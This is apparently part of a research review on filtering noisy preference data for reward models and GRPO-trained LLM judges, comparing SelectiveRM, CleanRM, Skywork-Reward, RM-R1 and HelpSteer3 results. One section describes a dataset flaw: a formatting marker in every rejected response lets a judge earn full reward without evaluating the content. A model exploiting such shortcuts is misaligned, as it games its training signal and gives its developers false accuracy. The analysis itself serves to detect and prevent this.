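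SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, trains scalar reward models on ratings of single responses. It matches each label with the model's predictions for similar responses but leaves a set share of the data unmatched, so the labels that fit worst have no influence. This is a softer form of filtering. On PKU-SafeRLHF with artificial noise, a reward model trained this way explained 77% of the variation in clean test labels, compared with 64% for ordinary training. The method depends on clean labels being more consistent than noisy ones, a limitation stated in the paper. Labels that reflect a minority taste also conflict with the labels of similar responses, so SelectiveRM would tend to exclude them too.

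Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, instead keep every label and use a small trusted set, equal to 5% of the training data, to estimate error rates for each response. Suppose 20% of the labels for a certain kind of response are wrong in either direction. If $\ell_1$ is the loss for the label "good" and $\ell_0$ the loss for "bad", the corrected loss for an observed "good" is

$$\tilde{\ell}_1 = \frac{0.8\,\ell_1 - 0.2\,\ell_0}{0.6}$$

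For a truly good response, averaging the corrected losses over right and wrong labels gives exactly $\ell_1$, the loss we would get if every label were right. On the same dataset, again with artificial noise, the method explained 80% of the variation, compared with 65% for ordinary training. The figure dropped to 69% when the method used one error rate for the whole dataset instead of estimating a separate rate for each response.

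Pan and colleagues leave preference pairs for future work. For a judge trained with GRPO, a correction of this kind would have the same problem as the vote share. If a pair's label has a probability $e$ of being wrong, the corrected reward is $(1-e)/(1-2e)$ for a matching verdict and $-e/(1-2e)$ for any other. Because the reward takes only two values, GRPO computes the same advantages as it would from the uncorrected label, for any $e$ below one half. This may explain some failures of noise correction in GRPO, though not those in mathematics experiments that changed the update in other ways.

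The correction would be preserved if it were applied after the division, but it would then multiply the advantages by $1/(1-2e)$, giving the noisiest pairs the most weight. A pair with a 40% error rate would count five times as much as a clean one. The updates would be right on average, but they would vary far more from pair to pair than with the weight of $2s-1$, which gives contested pairs less influence.

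All these corrections also assume that each pair has a true preference that noise has hidden. In an example from Pan and colleagues, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. They call both appropriate and note that neither quality is always more important, but they treat the practical response as the true preference and a vote for empathy as noise.

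## Whether smaller, cleaner sets give better judges

A filter removes wrong labels, but it also shrinks the training set and changes its mix of subjects, response lengths and difficulty. Any of these changes can affect a judge's accuracy. Most published comparisons test only the filtered set against the full one, so they cannot separate the effects of these changes.

### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, every training set comes from the same pool of pairs, and every judge is trained from the same base model. Suppose a developer has 60,000 pairs and a filter that keeps 36,000 of them.

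| Compare the filtered set with | Pairs | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| the full pool | 60,000 | whether filtering pays overall |
| a random subset | 36,000 | whether the choice of pairs matters, apart from their number |
| a random subset with the same mix of subjects and lengths | 36,000 | whether the gain comes from something other than the mix |

If the filtered set produces a better judge than the random subset but a worse one than the full pool, the filter picks good pairs but discards too many. If the random subset produces an equally good judge, filtering is no more useful than deleting pairs at random.

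Every run should also last the same number of steps. With GRPO, this doesn't guarantee equal learning, because a group of rollouts that all reach the same verdict produces no update. Suppose 40% of the pool consists of close pairs, and the filter removes all of them and only them. If groups split on 90% of close pairs and 34% of easy ones, as in the earlier example, 56% of groups would produce an update with the full pool but only 34% with the filtered set. The developer should report the number of split groups as well as the number of steps.

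Differences between judges are often small, so the test set has to be large. If two judges choose differently on 15% of $n$ test pairs, the standard error of the accuracy gap between them is about $\sqrt{0.15/n}$. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs that is 2.1 points, so a gap of less than about four points could be chance. Detecting a one-point gap would take about 6,000 pairs. Training results also vary with the random seed, so each training set needs runs with several seeds.

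Such a test takes a lot of compute for a large judge. Wang and colleagues used 3,264 node-hours, on nodes of eight H100 GPUs, to train a 49-billion-parameter judge on HelpSteer3-Preference, compared with 30 node-hours for a 70-billion-parameter scalar model. A smaller judge needs far less. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to compare answers about images. Its reinforcement learning stage took 12 hours on four GPUs. At that rate, three runs on each of the four sets would take six days.

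Neither of these papers reports the full comparison among its main results, and neither does RM-R1. *ELSPR*, which removed preference cycles, came closer by including a random control, but it trained its judge by imitation, and the judge improved only slightly. The case for smaller, cleaner sets therefore rests mostly on indirect evidence, much of it from scalar reward models.

### How 80,000 pairs beat 378,000

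Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, made the best-known claim that the quality of preference data matters more than its quantity. They assembled about 378,000 public preference pairs and selected about 80,000 of them. They then trained scalar reward models on both sets and on a mixture of 700,000 pairs that other researchers had compiled. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench and on its hard chat questions.

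| Training data | 8B model (%) | 27B model (%) | 8B, hard chat (%) | 27B, hard chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other researchers' 700,000 | 86.9 | 88.1 | 67.3 | 71.7 |
| Full 378,000 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 84.5 | 87.5 |
| Selected 80,000 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 87.3 | 91.4 |

Most of the gain over the 700,000 pairs came from using different sources. Selection added only 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. Hard chat questions account for all of the net gain in the smaller model and about four fifths of it in the larger.

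About 93% of the 378,000 pairs came from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets in which a reward model had chosen the winner and loser. Liu and colleagues ranked these pairs by the average score of the two responses. This favoured pairs with high-scoring responses, however far apart the two scores were, so the selection had little to do with disagreement. After lowering the scores of data from weaker models, they kept the top 30% in mathematics and in code and the top 10% of everything else.

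For safety prompts, they dropped the ordinary pairs because an early reward model already handled them well. They kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version had classified correctly, because training on all of them had hurt the model's general preferences more than it improved safety. Only this rule resembled an agreement filter, and the pairs it kept make up 8% of the final set.

Shrinking Magpie also gave the other sources more weight. One of them, OffsetBias, rose from about 2% of the data to 10%. It contains well-written responses with deliberate errors, and many hard chat questions test whether a judge can spot such errors. A random subset of Magpie of the same size would have raised OffsetBias's share just as much. The comparison lacks that control, so the change in the data mix could explain a good part of the result.

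The runs also differed in length. Liu and colleagues trained for two epochs on the 378,000 pairs and say this matched the number of updates in the other runs. But they also trained for two epochs on the selected set, which gives only about a fifth as many updates at the same batch size.

A later change shows how easily RewardBench scores move. After learning that some of their prompts overlapped with the benchmark, the researchers removed about 5,000 pairs. Removing leaked test material would normally lower a score, but accuracy rose by 0.6 points for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger. The researchers suspect that many of the removed pairs conflicted with the benchmark's preferences. For the smaller model, this unplanned gain was almost as large as the gain from selection.

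They then cleaned the set further by hand and with several language models, leaving 66,000 pairs. The scores rose to 94.9% and 96.3%, at least 1.8 points above the earlier models. This step is closer to filtering contested pairs, and it had a larger effect. But restoring 20,000 carefully chosen Magpie pairs they had discarded raised the scores again, to 95.5% and 96.8%. They did not release these models, partly because they could not tell whether the high scores reflected overfitting to the benchmark.

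### A fault that agreement filters miss

RM-R1's training data shows that a set can pass this kind of selection and still have a serious fault. Chen and colleagues found that in one Magpie subset, which made up about 30% of the Skywork set, every rejected response but no preferred response contained a stray formatting marker of the kind that opens a turn in a chat. The preferred responses were also typically single-turn, while the rejected ones had several turns. The researchers removed the whole subset, which was mainly mathematics and code.

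Even if all the labels in that subset were right, a judge could have earned full reward by looking for the marker, without reading the mathematics. An agreement filter would probably have kept these pairs, because reward models trained on them would learn the same shortcut and give the pairs large positive margins. Human annotators might not see the marker if their screen displayed only the formatted text.

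A developer can look for such faults by training a simple classifier on surface features like length, number of turns and unusual strings. If the classifier predicts the labels far better than chance, a judge can do the same. Some of these features may be legitimate reasons for a preference, so someone still has to read examples before deleting anything.

Chen and colleagues varied the training method in their ablations but did not measure the effect of removing the subset. They did compare different amounts of data, scoring a 32-billion-parameter judge by its average on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, the last of which covers 49 scenarios of helpfulness and harmlessness.

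| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Bare verdicts, about 9,000 pairs | 76.6 |
| Bare verdicts, full data | 77.4 |
| Judgments with reasoning, about 9,000 pairs | 79.2 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs | 81.2 |

When the judge was trained on bare verdicts, using about eight times as many pairs raised its score by only 0.8 points. A small set with written reasoning beat the full set without it. These results suggest that the number of pairs matters less than what the judge learns from each one, but the 9,000 pairs had not been filtered. The reinforcement learning stage added two points in total, so filtering its 64,000 pairs might change these benchmark scores by only a fraction of a point.

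### Size and quality in Skywork-Reward-V2

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from the later Skywork-Reward-V2, which again used scalar models. Liu and colleagues collected an early version of their data over eight rounds and, after each round, trained a model on everything gathered so far. The model trained on the original data scored 70.0 at the start. The table shows average benchmark scores after the eighth round.

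| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All pairs with their original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human verification and guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with flipped labels | 83.0 |

The filtered sets were smaller than the original and came from the same source, so this comparison includes two of the sets a fair test needs, but it lacks a random subset. That matters less than usual here because eight rounds of extra uncurated pairs had added only 2.2 points, so a random subset would probably also have scored between 70 and 72. The filter with human guidance scored about seven points higher than that.

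Without human guidance, the filter added only two points, and flipping labels raised the score only from 74.2 to 74.5. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the new information human annotators supplied, so a developer who filters only with existing votes or models shouldn't expect the larger gain.

In the next stage, adding another 12 million uncurated pairs with their original labels did not raise the model above its starting score. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on each of the popular public datasets and on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

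They also report that 1.8% of their 16 million pairs, roughly 290,000, was enough to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The figure seems to come from an early point in a single training run, not from a separate model trained to completion on a small set. It shows that the model learned quickly from the curated data, though it scored higher with more data.

The version trained on 40 million pairs outscored the version trained on 26 million, but its data was probably also a little cleaner, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or label quality mattered. The added pairs were ones the filter had discarded, with their labels flipped. When people checked random samples, they agreed with 92% of the flipped labels and 86% of the labels the filter had kept.

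### Judges trained on HelpSteer3

Wang and colleagues come closest to running data ablations on judges trained with GRPO, by training the same base model on different parts of HelpSteer3-Preference and on the older HelpSteer2-Preference. The pair counts include ties, which they left out of reward-model training.

| Training data | Pairs | Training steps | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
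| All of HelpSteer3 | 40,476 | 1,015 | 82.7 | 75.1 |
| General, STEM and code | 32,413 | 285 | 82.8 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 380 | 84.2 | 72.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 440 | 81.7 | 72.0 |

The multilingual subset has a fifth of the pairs and the lowest annotator agreement, yet the judge trained on it scored highest on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, the judge trained on the full set did best. Depending on the benchmark, the results could be used to support clean data, small data or large data.

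None of these comparisons isolates the effect of filtering, because every part of HelpSteer3 went through the same vote filter. The subsets also differ in language, subject, source of prompts and annotation company. The multilingual annotators' lower agreement may reflect milder grades more than noisier labels. Training ran for up to four epochs on the smaller sets and up to two on the larger ones, and the final judges' training lengths differ by more than a factor of three.

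The reward was also different from the usual verdict reward. The judge rates the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5 and then grades the comparison from 1 (the first is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). For a correctly formatted judgment, the reward is

$$R = -|P_1 - G_1| - |P_2 - G_2| - |P_r - G_r|$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the judge's helpfulness ratings, $P_r$ is its comparison grade, and each $G$ is the corresponding human value. A badly formatted judgment loses another 100 points.

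Under this reward, a judge can score higher for a wrong verdict than for a right one. Suppose annotators slightly prefer the first response, which is a grade of 3. A judge that answers 4 picks the wrong response but is off by one grade, while a judge that answers 1 picks the right response but is off by two. If their helpfulness ratings are equally accurate, the judge that answers 4 gets the higher reward. Label noise would therefore affect judges trained with this reward differently from a judge trained only on whether its verdict matches the label.

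The score gaps are also small. On JudgeBench, the judge trained on all the data got ten more pairs right than the multilingual judge, which got one more right than the HelpSteer2 judge. On RM-Bench, the multilingual judge's 1.5-point lead comes mostly from the chat category, which has only 129 of the 1,327 prompts but counts for a quarter of the score.

The multilingual judge's lead also depends on style. When the worse response was longer or more heavily formatted, it scored 75.1%, compared with 71.2% for the judge trained on everything. When style favoured the better response, it scored slightly lower than the other judge. The multilingual data may have taught the judge to rely less on length and formatting, an effect largely unrelated to how many labels were wrong.

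Two other choices affected scores more than the training set did. When Wang and colleagues started from an ordinary instruction-following model instead of a reasoning model, the judge trained on all the data scored 53.4% on JudgeBench instead of 75.1%. Averaging 32 judgments raised the reasoning-based judge's score to 78.6%, a gain larger than the gap between the best and worst of the four training sets.

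Results from scalar models trained on HelpSteer3 show why a filtered set should be compared with a random subset of the same size. A model trained on only the 4,918 STEM pairs scored 78.4% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench. The model trained on all of HelpSteer3, about eight times as much data, scored 78.5% and 68.9%. Nobody had filtered the STEM pairs more strictly than the rest. If a filter had produced a set of that size with the same scores, readers could have wrongly credited the filter.

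Combining the subsets also affected scalar models and judges differently. On JudgeBench, the judge trained on the full set did best, but the scalar model trained on it did worse than scalar models trained on only general or only code pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that judges adapt better to the different demands of the subsets. If so, a filter that helps a scalar model by making its data more uniform might help a judge less.

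### Training on the pairs a filter would drop

Zhang and colleagues did nearly the opposite of agreement filtering. They had GPT-4o judge 200,000 pairs, giving it up to three attempts to match each label, and fine-tuned their judge on its reasoning. For reinforcement learning, they kept only the pairs whose label GPT-4o missed on its first attempt, including those it never matched. They regard these as the harder pairs, where the two responses differ less.

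They set GPT-4o's temperature to zero, which makes repeated attempts nearly identical. For most of the selected pairs, GPT-4o therefore probably never matched the label. An agreement filter using GPT-4o would have discarded these pairs as suspect.

The resulting judge scored 71.9% on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of answers about images. The previous best open model, which was trained on more than a million examples, scored 65.8%. So a judge trained by reinforcement learning on disputed pairs can still perform well. This fits how GRPO learns, since it updates the judge using pairs on which the judge's verdicts differ.

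But Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version on the easy pairs or on a random selection, so we can't tell whether choosing hard pairs helped or hurt. They also added a reward bonus for reasoning that supported a correct verdict, and changed the training algorithm to prevent instability. The hard pairs must also contain some wrong labels, probably at a higher rate than the other pairs.

### Benchmarks made of clear-cut pairs

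The main benchmarks are also strictly filtered. In RM-Bench's chat questions, the two responses can differ by a single word, but people have verified that one is right and the other wrong. Neither RM-Bench nor JudgeBench includes many pairs on which careful people would disagree, so handling such pairs badly barely lowers a judge's score.

A hypothetical example shows how testing only on clear pairs can change which judge looks better. Suppose a judge trained on filtered data picks the majority's choice on 90% of clear pairs and 58% of contested ones, while a judge trained on all the data does so on 87% and 66%. The first judge scores three points higher on a benchmark of clear pairs. But if 40% of the pairs in actual use are contested, the second judge scores higher overall, by 78.6% to 77.2%. The second judge is more accurate whenever contested pairs make up more than about 27% of the total.

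In Liu and colleagues' comparison of public datasets, a scalar model trained on 100,000 Arena votes scored only 58.4% on RM-Bench and averaged 61.7 over seven benchmarks. Its score of 69.4% on PPE Preference, which measures agreement with human votes, was the highest of any dataset. A developer who chose data by RM-Bench would discard these votes. But PPE Preference also draws on Arena votes, so it favours this dataset.

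Annotators can also agree on preferences that a benchmark doesn't measure. The code subset of HelpSteer3 has the highest agreement of the four subsets, yet a scalar model trained only on it got just 23 of JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs right. Wang and colleagues point out that their annotators also considered comments and coding style, while JudgeBench measures only correctness. Cleaner labels for the same preferences would not have improved the model's JudgeBench score much.

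GPT-4 labelled the correct answers to some of RewardBench's hard chat questions, which according to Wang and colleagues gives an advantage to models trained on GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4 also labelled OffsetBias, the dataset whose share rose when the Skywork team cut down Magpie. Part of the gain on hard chat questions may therefore come from a closer match with GPT-4's preferences.

A better test set would contain several independent votes per pair, so that accuracy could be reported separately for unanimous, mildly contested and closely split pairs. The closely split pairs also need a measure other than accuracy, because when people split 60–40, even the best possible judge matches only 60% of individual votes. For these pairs, the judge's confidence is more informative than its choice.

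### From benchmark scores to trained models

A language model trained with the help of a judge or scalar reward model is usually called a policy. Liu and colleagues trained two policies using four of their scalar models. The last two columns show the trained policies' average results on four tests.

| Scalar reward model | RewardBench (%) | Average of seven benchmarks (%) | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
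|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, supervised training only | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The average over seven benchmarks ranks the reward models in the same order as the policies. RewardBench alone doesn't, because it puts the older 27-billion-parameter model above the newer 4-billion-parameter one. One reward model scored 93.1% on RewardBench, but the Llama policy trained with it was worse than with supervised training alone. Better curated data seems to have produced better policies here, but the newer models also used far more data.

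Wang and colleagues found a less reassuring pattern when they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy against three scalar models and tested it on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts.

| Scalar reward model | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | Policy's Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, starting policy | – | – | 62.4 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Earlier NVIDIA model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |
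| HelpSteer3, English | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |

The model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest of the three trained policies. The earlier NVIDIA model scored almost 12 points lower on RM-Bench, but its policy did much better. The three policies ranked in the same order on the other two policy tests, MT Bench and WildBench.

The comparison isn't fully controlled. Each policy trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, and the English run lasted 430 steps, compared with 90 for the multilingual run and 100 for the earlier model's. Longer training may explain some of the English model's lead, but it can't explain why the earlier model beat the multilingual one after nearly the same number of steps.

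Response length may be part of the explanation. Long responses influenced the multilingual model much less, which helps on RM-Bench. The language models that grade the policy tests may give detailed answers higher scores. In one example, a user asked for a folk tune in a text-based music notation. The policy trained with the multilingual model wrote the tune and a short note about it. The policy trained with the English model added a guide to the notation, software recommendations and tips for composing. Whether these additions improve the answer depends on the user.

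All of these policies trained against scalar models. Wang and colleagues consider judges much less practical for training policies because of how much computation they need. To find out whether filtering gives judges that train better policies, a developer would have to train a policy against the judge from each training set, with the same prompts and number of steps, and ask people to compare the policies' answers.
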